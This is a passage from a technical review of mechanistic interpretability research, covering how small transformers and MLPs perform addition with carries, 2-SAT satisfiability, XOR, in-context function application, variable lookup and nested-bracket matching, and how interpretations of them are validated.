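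Baeumel and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms handle the carry, which would resemble Kruthoff's division between adding and carrying. However, they had selected the neurons on problems without carries, so the selection could not pick up neurons that respond specifically to carries. They also review rival accounts of arithmetic in large models, including many simple heuristics working together and, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one pathway for the answer's rough size and another for its last digit.

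The off-by-one errors that Kruthoff produced by ablation also occur in intact models. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that most of its mistakes were of this kind. They propose that the model computes the carry into each column by adding everything to the right of that column, dividing by the column's place value, and rounding down a continuous estimate of the result. For the hundreds column of 348 + 275, the result is (48 + 75)/100 = 1.23, which gives a carry of 1. For 348 + 251 it is 0.99, so a slight overestimate would produce an unwanted carry. As this account predicts, mistakes were most frequent when the result was close to a whole number.

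Wen and colleagues also shifted vectors in the final layer from the typical position for one digit and carry towards the typical position for the next digit and a larger carry. The model's answer changed after a smaller shift for examples near the boundary than for typical ones. Because the direction of the shift combined the change in carry with the change in output digit, the shift may have raised the next digit's score without acting on the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not locate the circuit that performs the addition.

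## Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied

The sorting and addition algorithms above are described in words, and ablations support those descriptions one part at a time. A researcher can also write the supposed algorithm as a program and replace parts of the network with its steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) did this with a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They also proposed general conditions, or axioms, that any such program should meet.

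### Formulas and truth assignments

A 2-SAT formula consists of clauses with two literals each. A literal is a variable such as $x_0$ or its negation, $\neg x_0$. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. For example, $(x_0\lor x_1)\land(x_1\lor\neg x_2)$ is true if $x_0$ is true and the other two variables are false. One such assignment is enough to make a formula satisfiable (SAT). The following formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT):

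$$(x_0\lor x_1)\land(x_0\lor\neg x_1)\land(\neg x_0\lor x_1)\land(\neg x_0\lor\neg x_1)$$

Each of the four possible assignments makes one of its clauses false:

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | $\neg x_0\lor\neg x_1$ |
| True | False | $\neg x_0\lor x_1$ |
| False | True | $x_0\lor\neg x_1$ |
| False | False | $x_0\lor x_1$ |

Without the clause in any one row, the assignment in that row would satisfy the formula.

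The task has two levels because a solver must group the literals into clauses before it can check the clauses together. With five variables, it can try all 32 assignments. For large formulas, following implications is faster. For example, $x_0\lor x_1$ means that if $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ must be true. If chains of such implications lead to a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. Both methods always give the right answer, so a model's accuracy can't show which one it uses.

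Palumbo and colleagues generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and trained the network on 60% of them. The network takes a formula as a string of literals and brackets ending in a colon, where it predicts SAT or UNSAT. It has one attention head in the first layer, four in the second and 512 neurons in each MLP. It reached 99.76% accuracy on the test formulas.

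### Reading clauses and checking assignments

In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the literal before it. Most other tokens attend to the start of the string. In the second layer, the colon attends mostly to the second literals. Palumbo and colleagues infer that the first layer stores each clause at the position of its second literal and that the second layer collects the clauses from those positions.

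Attention maps of sample formulas can miss exceptions, so the researchers also computed a worst case from the weights. For each clause, they combined the lowest score its own literals could receive with the highest score every other token could receive. Most of the attention still stayed within the clause. The first clause was an exception, but there the rest of the attention went to the opening bracket, which contains no information about the formula.

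Attention in the second layer was less informative, so they turned to the MLP at the colon. The scores for SAT and UNSAT are almost exact opposites, so it is enough to explain the SAT score. The part of the residual stream that bypasses this MLP lowered the SAT score on every formula they tested, by less than six units, so a SAT answer depends on the MLP. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect, and all 34 raise the SAT score. Each tends to be active on formulas that particular assignments satisfy. This suggests that the neurons together check every assignment, and that the network outputs SAT if any neuron is active enough.

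A single neuron can check an assignment by responding to the clauses that rule it out. Suppose the first layer gives each clause $c$ a fixed vector, and let $N_c$ be the number of times $c$ occurs in the formula. The input to a neuron is then

$$b+\sum_{h}\frac{\sum_c N_c\,e^{s_{hc}}\,u_{hc}}{\sum_c N_c\,e^{s_{hc}}}$$

where $s_{hc}$ is the attention score that head $h$ gives to the clause, $u_{hc}$ is the clause's effect on the neuron through that head, and $b$ is a constant. If $b$ is positive and $u_{hc}$ is strongly negative for every clause that the assignment makes false, and zero for all others, the neuron is active only when no such clause is present.

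The trained neurons are less tidy, because several assignments affect the same neuron and some lower its activation. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of this step. The simpler version lists the assignments that activate each neuron on average, and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses a small decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent assignments that lower its activation.

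### Axioms for an acceptable interpretation

To compare the program with the network, Palumbo and colleagues divided both into three steps: reading the clauses, checking assignments, and combining the results into an answer. Here, $t_i$ is the network's $i$-th step and $p_i$ is the program's. The first $i$ steps in sequence are $t_{\le i}$ for the network and $p_{\le i}$ for the program, while $t_{<i}$ and $t_{>i}$ are the network's steps before and after step $i$.

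Comparing the network with the program requires translating between the network's vectors and the program's symbols. An abstraction function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations into symbols. For the first step, it compares the vector at each clause's second literal with a typical vector for every possible clause and returns the most similar clause. For the second step, it marks each of the 34 neurons as active if its value exceeds 0.5. A concretization function $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations, for example by inserting a clause's typical vector.

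Each axiom requires an equation to hold with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ for a random input $x$, so $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate:

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))=p_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | Program and network, run separately from the input, reach the same intermediate result |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))=p_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))$ | One program step, starting from the network's own previous result, matches the network's next result |
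| Prefix replaceability | $t(x)=t_{>i}(\gamma_i(p_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | The answer stays the same if the program replaces the network up to step $i$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x)=t_{>i}(\gamma_i(p_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x)))))$ | The answer stays the same if the program replaces step $i$ alone |

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each step differs from the network on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, a chain of $i$ steps may differ on up to $i\epsilon$. Ten steps with an error of 5% each could produce the wrong intermediate result for half of all inputs. For replaceability, even this weak bound requires additional assumptions.

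Palumbo and colleagues also sketch two stricter axioms, under which one could compile the program back into a network with the same weights, or at least the same architecture. They leave these to future work.

### What the replacements revealed

They tested the axioms on 80,000 formulas. The table gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for each error rate:

| Program step | Intermediate result differs | Answer changes after replacement |
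|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Checking assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Checking assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

For these steps, the prefix and component tests gave the same results because the program's clauses matched the network's in every test formula (ignoring the order of the two literals).

Replacing the first step tests what information the second layer depends on from the first, whereas an ablation could only show that it depends on the first layer. The second layer received only the typical vectors of the ten clauses, with averages at all other positions, and still gave its usual answer for about 96% of formulas, so the identities of the clauses are nearly sufficient. The remaining 4% show that it also uses other information, even though the abstraction function recovered every clause. The typical vectors leave out whatever the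 first-layer head takes from earlier clauses, and the averages remove any variation at the colon.

The neurons' error rates look high partly because a formula counts as a match only if all 34 predictions are right. If errors were independent, an error rate of 18.2% would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron, and 30.9% to about 1.1%.

More surprisingly, the simple lists describe the neurons worse than the decision trees do but preserve the answer better. This is probably because the lists together make a better 2-SAT solver. The network is wrong on about 0.24% of formulas, so a perfect solver using any method would disagree with it at about that rate. The lists come close, disagreeing on 0.3%. Once the program has replaced nearly the whole network, agreement on the answer mostly shows that the program solves the task, and is weak evidence that the network uses the same method. Palumbo and colleagues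 similarly criticize causal scrubbing and similar tests for comparing outputs without directly comparing the intermediate results.

The final step is also simpler in the program than in the network. The program returns SAT if any neuron is active. This rule disagreed with the network's answer on at most 0.43% of formulas when applied to the network's neurons with the threshold of 0.5. But when Palumbo and colleagues wrote the program's predictions back into the network, they had to set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the network's answer changed for up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists.

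The output weights explain why. Each neuron raises the SAT score by at least 2.9 units per unit of activation, so an activation of 0.5 may add only about 1.5 units, while the MLP may need to overcome a deficit of almost six. The network often does this by adding the contributions of several moderately active neurons. The amplification in the translation turns this sum into a logical OR, which a reader of the program may not notice.

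More generally, a flexible enough translation can make a wrong program satisfy the axioms. Suppose a network computes $1/x$ at a point where the program computes $x$. For positive numbers, each value determines the other, so exchanging values between inputs cannot reveal the mistake. The axioms can detect it if the translations must be linear, but not if $\alpha$ may take the reciprocal.

Whether an account passes also depends on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to Nanda and colleagues' earlier account of a one-layer network that adds modulo 113. The intermediate results in that account are continuous numbers. The account passed without an error when two results counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the results of the second step to one decimal place, the match failed completely.

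The errors were also measured on only one trained network and on random ten-clause formulas. Training with other seeds may produce other solutions, as it did for sorting. A simplified description that matches a network on familiar inputs can also fail on new ones.

### Several explanations for one network

The lists and the decision trees are two descriptions of the same 34 neurons, and both preserve the network's answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained MLPs small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

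They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every subnetwork by itself, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way consistent with their activations. They found 85 such subnetworks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

The algorithm-first search began with two logical formulas for XOR. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate results and tested those neurons by patching. After each patch, the network's output had to match the result of making the same change in the formula. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each formula.

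As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

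Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In an XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, one neuron computes NAND (not both inputs are true) if the boundary between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, and NOR (neither is true) if it is at 0.321. This is what one would expect from a graded value that falls with the number of true inputs, and each gate captures part of it. Two of the formulas that passed in the same network are

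$$(A\lor B)\land\neg(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\land B)\lor\neg(A\lor B)\big)$$

These are the same by De Morgan's law, and they use the same neurons with true and false exchanged. But each formula also had two possible locations, because either of two neurons could represent $A\lor B$, and relabelling cannot remove that ambiguity.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small noise added in some runs, so few observations constrain an interpretation. The 2-SAT program had to match 34 neurons on 80,000 formulas, which leaves much less room for alternative interpretations but does not rule them out. The consistency condition that Méloux and colleagues imposed on their logic gates is close to component equivalence, and thousands of interpretations satisfied it.

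They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which are only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. Each of these could complete any valid subnetwork of the earlier layers, so the full network has either no valid subnetwork or at least 3,209. But the part they enumerated is as small as the XOR networks, so the result does not show how ambiguous the wide layers are.

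Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several working explanations may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different entities but make the same predictions. Finding the one algorithm that a network runs requires stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They think it is more promising to require researchers to account for all of a network's internal states and give a reason for anything left out. For the 2-SAT program, this would mean explaining the graded activations and the 4% of answers that changed with the typical vectors.

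### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network can have several interpretations and ask the narrower question of whether two networks share one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare families of networks without first writing down an algorithm.

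Their method creates variants of each network by changing components that appear to play no part in the task. It then checks whether variants of the same network have more similar internal vectors than variants of different networks. Vectors count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other, and vice versa. Each of $n$ rounds makes two such comparisons. If $s$ is the number in which a variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the other network's variant, the score is

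$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the two families are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer in about half of the comparisons, so $s\approx n$ and the score is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, $s=2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, built each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

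Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this task and models in the Pythia family use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

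They also proved bounds that relate the similarity of internal vectors to the equivalence of interpretations. In simplified form, the upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two families of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' internal vectors, and each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, its $\kappa$ is large and similar vectors prove little.

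For sorting or 2-SAT, such a comparison could help group networks from many seeds before anyone analyses one of each kind in detail. But some ambiguity would remain, because the experimenter must already know which components are irrelevant to the task to create variants of a trained network. For XOR, that would depend on which of the 85 perfect subnetworks the experimenter used.

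## Applying a newly defined function to new arguments

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a transformer that receives the rule in its input. Each prompt defines a function by an example, and the network has to apply that function to other symbols. In sorting, addition and 2-SAT, the rule is the same for every input, so training can build it into the weights. Li and McClelland's six-task network had to choose between rules, but it had learned all of them in training.

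### The task and the model

This is one of their prompts, in shortened form:

`A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue pink`

The question is `A S B`, and the rest is the information needed to answer it. A, B and D stand for red, blue and pink, and S is a function. In the example at the end, S turns B and D into pink, blue, pink, which is the colour of the second argument, then the first, then the second again. Applying S to A and B therefore gives blue, red, blue.

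The task uses six colours and nine symbols. An episode (one prompt with its answer) assigns colours to three or four symbols and defines two to four functions. Each function takes one or two arguments and returns two to five colours. A symbol that stands for a colour in one episode can stand for a function in the next.

The model has an encoder and a decoder, each with two layers and eight attention heads per layer. The encoder processes the prompt, and every token in it can attend to every other. The decoder produces the answer one colour at a time, beginning from a start token. Some of its heads use cross-attention, taking their queries from the answer so far and their keys and values from the encoder. Information can therefore pass through four attention layers in a row, twice as many as in the other two-layer networks. Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that a compact transformer of this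 kind can combine familiar elements in new ways. After training on 10,000 episodes, the model reached 94% accuracy on 2,000 held-out ones.

No held-out episode repeats a whole combination of colours and functions from training, but the elements can recur. A function of two arguments that returns two to five colours can follow at most $2^2+2^3+2^4+2^5=60$ patterns. The training episodes contain about 30,000 function definitions, so even the rarest pattern probably occurs at least a hundred times. The test therefore combines familiar patterns with new symbols and colours. A network could pass by recognising which of the 60 patterns it has been given, and accuracy alone does not rule this out.

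### From colours to positions and back

Tang and colleagues describe a different solution, in three steps that they call unbind, rebind and produce.

Unbinding replaces each colour in the example with the place of its argument. In the second encoder layer, one head attends from pink, on the right side of the example, to D on the left and copies D's position in the prompt. Another head attends from pink to the function symbol, S, and copies S's position. Counting bars and equals signs, D is token 19 and S is token 18, so D comes directly after S and is the third item in `B S D`. For blue, the positions are 17 for B and 18 for S, so B is the first item. The right side of the example now contains the pattern third, first, third, regardless of which colours were used.

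Rebinding attaches the new arguments to these places. In the first encoder layer, a "question-broadcast" head attends from A and B in the colour assignments to A and B in the question, and copies their places in the question. In the second layer, a "primitive-pairing" head attends from each colour to its symbol and copies the symbol's place. Red is then labelled "first" and blue "third".

The decoder then produces the output. A "scanner" head in its first layer moves along the right side of the example, one colour per output, and copies the place in the pattern. The "output head" in the second layer attends to a colour with the same place in the question and returns it:

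| Output | Scanner head attends to | Place in the example | Colour with that place in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pink | third | blue |
| 2 | blue | first | red |
| 3 | pink | third | blue |

The blue token in the example has two labels, because B is first in `B S D` but third in `A S B`. The network has to keep these labels separate, presumably in different subspaces of the vector, much as the induction circuit does with a token and its predecessor. The output head's query contains a place in the example, and its keys contain places in the question, so the circuit uses both Q- and K-composition. The two kinds of label reach the output head by separate routes, and the encoder can compute them in parallel.

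How the network compares the positions of D and S is less certain. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that the comparison happens after the two retrieval heads (those that attend from pink to D and to S) have copied the positions, and in their diagram they place the subtraction in the scanner head. They left the MLPs out of the analysis because an earlier study had found them less relevant to induction. But the second encoder MLP lies directly between the retrieval heads and the scanner, so it could compute the comparison. It may not be needed, because the network encodes positions as sine and cosine waves, and the slowest of these are almost straight lines over a short prompt, so a linear readout could subtract one position from the other. Mean-ablating the MLP and checking whether the scanner's output still separates "first" from "third" would help show whether the MLP makes the comparison.

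### Working backwards from the answer

Tang and colleagues discovered the heads in reverse order, starting from the output. The logits depend linearly on the decoder's final residual stream once one adjusts for the last layer normalisation. Each decoder head $h$ therefore makes a separate contribution to the logit of a token $t$,

$$c_h(t)=u_t^\top h(x)$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. One head contributed most to the correct colours. For the first three colours of an answer, it attended most to the colour that came next in over 90% of cases. Two other heads partly compensated for it on later colours. Its output for a colour also aligned closely with that colour's unembedding vector, as one would expect of a head that copies.

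This score covers only direct contributions, and encoder heads have no direct route to the logits. Tang and colleagues therefore used path patching to find out which encoder heads supply the output head's keys. They fixed the output head's queries at their normal values, so any change in its attention had to come from the keys. Then they mean-ablated the routes from all encoder heads but one and measured how often the output head still attended most to the correct colour.

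The primitive-pairing head contributed most. To trace back one more step, the researchers gave the primitive-pairing head's values genuine input from only one earlier head at a time and inserted the result into the output head's keys. This identified the question-broadcast head. Random resampling gave qualitatively similar results to mean ablation.

On the query side, path patching led to the scanner head. No single encoder head could supply all the input the scanner head required, so Tang and colleagues instead removed one encoder head at a time, leaving the others intact. This identified the two retrieval heads.

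### Keeping one head and removing one

Let $f(H)$ be the output head's attention accuracy when only the heads in the set $H$ provide genuine input, and let $N$ be the set of all heads under test. Keeping one head measures $f(\{h\})$, while removing one measures the loss $f(N)-f(N\setminus\{h\})$. These tests can identify entirely different heads, depending on how the information is distributed:

| The later head needs | Suppliers | Keeping one finds | Removing one finds |
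|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two heads that each supply A | Both | Neither |
| A and B | One head for A, one for B | Neither | Both |
| A and B | Two heads for A, one for B | None | Only the head for B |

Tang and colleagues use the cases in the first two rows to explain their choice of test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same contrast in terms of OR and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that removing signals cannot recover a complete OR gate and restoring them cannot recover a complete AND gate.

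The last row, which is not in Tang and colleagues' paper, combines the two cases. They keep one head by default and remove one instead if no dominant head emerges. Here, that procedure would find the head for B but miss both heads for A, unless the experimenter also removed heads in pairs. Their network is close to this case, because another head also attends from the colours to their symbols on the left, though its role is less dominant. Removing one head at a time still found the main one, presumably because the other could not fully replace it.

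### Clusters that disappear

Path patching showed which heads matter to the output head, but not whether they transmit positions. To test this, Tang and colleagues ran PCA on the question-broadcast head's output for the symbols in the colour assignments. Symbols in first and third place in the question formed separate clusters. The colours formed similar clusters in the primitive-pairing head's output and in the output head's keys.

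They also measured how much of the variance the place accounts for. If $y_i$ is a vector, $\bar y_{k(i)}$ the mean of all vectors with the same place and $\bar y$ the overall mean, this share is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y_{k(i)}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

Ablating the question-broadcast head and a similar head in the same layer removed the clusters from the primitive-pairing head's output. Ablating the primitive-pairing head together with a similar head disrupted the clusters in the output head's keys.

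The query-side experiments tested both sufficiency and necessity. With only the two retrieval heads left in the encoder, the scanner's output still formed clusters by place in the example. Ablating either retrieval head disrupted these clusters. Ablating the scanner and two similar decoder heads removed the clusters from the output head's queries.

The ablations show where the information about places comes from. But $R^2$ measures only variance, so a linear probe on the ablated vectors would better test whether the label is gone.

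Tang and colleagues conclude that both retrieval heads are necessary for the full information about places, and the disrupted clusters support this. But when they removed heads from the whole network one at a time, no single removal significantly reduced its performance. So neither head is necessary for the right answer, even though both are necessary for the representation within one circuit.

### Swapping two positions

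If the output head matches positions, swapping the positions of A and B should redirect its attention. Tang and colleagues made this swap in the values of the question-broadcast head, the earliest point on the key route. They swapped only the position embeddings, left the symbols' identities unchanged, and froze the output head's queries.

In the prompt above, red would then have the label "third" and blue the label "first". The query for the first output still contains "third", so the output head should attend to red instead of blue. If the whole network followed the swap, the answer would change from blue, red, blue to red, blue, red.

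The output head's attention shifted as predicted. As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled the position embeddings at random, which did not produce the same systematic shift. The effect therefore depends on which positions the symbols receive, not just on disturbing the head's input. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because the hypothesis predicted where the attention would move.

The effect on the answers was much smaller. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. A complete switch would have made every colour wrong in answers to two-argument questions, reducing accuracy on those questions almost to zero. The logits moved in the expected direction, down for the original colours and up for the swapped ones, and random shuffling did not reproduce this either. But the shift was usually too small to change the answer.

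Tang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the two other decoder heads that contribute to the output. Another reason may be that the similar head next to the question-broadcast head still supplied the original positions. In the preprint, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), they reported only the change in attention, which they took as a sign that they had identified the sufficient pathways. The output test in the journal version shows that other pathways can preserve most answers.

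Scoring the outputs against the swapped answer, as Kruthoff did when he added the missing carry, would make the test more precise. An accuracy of 76% does not show how many of the new errors are the predicted ones. Swapping the positions in both first-layer heads at once would also show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the second head.

### Looking for a vector that represents the function

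Earlier studies of larger models found "function vectors", activations that represent a whole transformation. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the function from the internal vectors at all token positions, but the probes performed at chance level. The team concludes that the network transfers the pattern by matching positions and stores no explicit function vector.

The result is evidence against a simple alternative, in which the network recognises one of the 60 patterns and stores its identity as a direction in the vector for S. It does not rule out a non-linear code, or one spread over several tokens. The proposed mechanism itself spreads the pattern over three tokens, with "third" at the first pink, "first" at blue and "third" at the second pink. Together, these labels fully specify the function.

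Under this account, a probe that reads one position at a time should score slightly above chance, because a label meaning "second argument" at the first pink rules out half of the possible patterns. A result at chance could therefore mean that the probes were not sensitive enough to detect partial information. Probing for each entry of the pattern separately, or for all of them from the whole right side of the example, would be more informative.

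Large language models may handle rules differently. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces a three-stage circuit (abstraction, induction, retrieval) in three model families. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no example, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Patches from the induction stage also worked between prompts that had no tokens in common, so the information they transferred was at least partly independent of the particular tokens. Injecting function vectors into prompts without examples also improved accuracy. The small network may not need such a vector because its prompt always lists the pattern colour by colour, and the scanner can read the entries one at a time.

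### A fixed format and one further model

The network depends on the exact format of its training prompts. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, changing `A S B` to `S A B`, performance fell to chance. The new format puts an argument in second position, where none had appeared during training. A network that matches fixed positions would be expected to fail here, but so would one that relies on the format in some other way. The result therefore shows a limit on what the network can do, but doesn't confirm how it solves the task in the original format.

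Tang and colleagues trained a second model to test whether the circuit was specific to one network. This model had three encoder and three decoder layers with four heads per layer, and its functions took up to five arguments and returned up to 16 colours. It reached 96.0% accuracy, and the same search found a similar circuit, except that a single head performed the roles of both the primitive-pairing head and the head that retrieves an argument's position. The researchers suggest that this is because the two roles are similar and each layer has fewer heads. The roles were not fully separate in the original model either, since the researchers had to ablate both heads together to disrupt the clusters in the keys.

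The second model differs from the original in depth, number of heads and training data, so the resemblance suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on one configuration. But, as with the two kinds of sorting network, it would take training runs with many seeds to find out how often the mechanism appears.

### Looking up numbers before adding them

A network with one head per layer cannot have a backup head in the same layer. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained such a network, with two layers and an MLP only in the second, to look up variables and add their values. For example, if a prompt sets c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, the answer to f + 19 is 36. The task has 12 variables and uses addition modulo 59, so 58 + 1 gives 0. Some questions contain two variables, and others contain only numbers.

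In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable in front of it, so 17 acquires the label f. The equals sign, where the network gives its answer, attends to both operands and also acquires the label f. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number with the matching label. An induction head finds its target the same way, but this head passes the number to the MLP for addition instead of returning it.

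Exoo and colleagues tested the addition separately. They took what the second-layer head would copy from two numbers $a$ and $b$, left out everything else in the residual stream, and computed the answer as

$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a)+OV_2(b)\big)$$

where $OV_2$ is the head's copying operation and $W_U$ the unembedding. This was correct for 99.94% of all pairs, or all but two of 3,481. The vectors that entered the MLP were also nearly the same whether the question contained the numbers themselves or variables with those values. The network therefore appears to reuse one addition mechanism for both.

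This experiment isolates a sufficient part of the network more cleanly than anything in the study by Tang and colleagues, but only for half of the task. The 99.94% result does not test the lookup, because the experimenters supplied the correct numbers. The evidence for the lookup comes from attention patterns and from the weights, where the second layer's score was highest when two labels belonged to the same variable. A swap like the position swap of Tang and colleagues could test the lookup. Exchanging the labels of 17 and 42 should make the network compute 42 + 19 and answer 2 instead of 36.

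Linear probes could predict the network's answer from the vector leaving the MLP, but not from the vector entering it. That vector already contains both numbers, which determine the sum, so the probes failed even though the information was present.

Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, including sums with variables. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand places. The trained network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in unfamiliar places. By contrast, Tang and colleagues saw performance collapse when they moved the function symbol, but it had always been in the same place in their training prompts. In the addition task, other variables had appeared in both operand places, so training favored treating the two places alike.

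The network learned to add numbers early and learned the lookup abruptly between training steps 5,300 and 5,400. It still failed on sums with the variable b in its excluded place until about step 14,500, because attention from the equals sign to b was too weak. This weakness was gone by step 16,000. A second run went through the same stages at different times, but k was the variable that received too little attention.

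To explain how the lookup can build on the addition, Exoo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the addition and the first layer are already in place. They showed that one training step on questions with one variable then changes the second layer's attention matrix mainly by

$$\sum_v \phi_v(\phi_v+p)^\top$$

Here $\phi_v$ is the first layer's copy of variable $v$, and $p$ is the position vector of the equals sign. The part $\phi_v\phi_v^\top$ raises the attention score when the operand and an assigned number are labeled with the same variable. The part with $p$ raises the score of every assigned number, which further training would have to correct. The approximation requires many more numbers and positions than variables, but the trained network had 59 numbers and only 16 positions for its 12 variables. The calculation is therefore more useful as a plausible explanation of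 the order of learning than as a quantitative account of this network.

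## Nested brackets and the limits of inspecting one part at a time

In the earlier examples, researchers often got their first idea of a mechanism from attention maps, because the heads attended to the tokens that a sensible algorithm would need. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a two-layer transformer can match nested brackets without any such pattern. Myopic methods examine one component at a time, such as a single attention map or weight matrix.

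### Brackets, depth and a stack

A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets. `[()]` is correct, but `([)]` is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded language $\mathsf{Dyck}_{k,D}$ has $k$ types of bracket and a depth of at most $D$.

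A simple algorithm processes such strings with a stack, a list that changes only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last one when the matching closing bracket arrives. For `[(){}]`, the steps are:

| Token | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | `[` | 1 | `]` |
| `(` | `[ (` | 2 | `)` |
| `)` | `[` | 1 | `]` |
| `{` | `[ {` | 2 | `}` |
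| `}` | `[` | 1 | `]` |
| `]` | empty | 0 | none |

The task has two levels because the closing bracket must match the last unmatched opening bracket, which need not be the nearest one. After `[(){}`, the nearest opening bracket is `{`, but it is already closed.

Transformers have no stack, but in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a two-layer transformer that does the job of a stack when nesting depth is bounded. The first head can attend equally to all tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position $t$, the average of these values is the depth divided by $t$, which the first MLP converts into a code for the depth. The second head then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the bracket that would be on top of a stack.

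Trained networks seemed to work similarly. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) reported attention maps compatible with a stack-based recogniser. Wen and colleagues treated this stack-like pattern as the standard meaning of an interpretable attention map and asked whether a correct network must have it.

### Matching brackets by cancellation

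They proved that it need not, and that the second head can attend equally to every token. Suppose each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and its matching closing bracket adds the opposite vector. In `[(){}`, the vectors for the round brackets cancel, as do those for the curly brackets. Only the vector for "square bracket at depth 1" remains, and the MLP can use it to identify `]` as the only closing bracket allowed. If several brackets are open, the sum contains one vector for each, and the MLP uses the current depth to pick the innermost.

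In this solution, the value vectors do what the attention weights do in a stack-like solution. The attention map is the same flat pattern for every string of a given length, so it contains no information about brackets. The network needs a start token, because otherwise `[` and `[[` would produce the same average. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way exceeded 99% accuracy.

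Their main theorem describes which attention patterns permit a perfect solution. It assumes a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. It also assumes that the network scales the second head's output to a fixed length and minimises the squared error on strings of every length.

Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and let $q$ be the vector for the closing bracket at the current position. With $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, a token $x$ contributes

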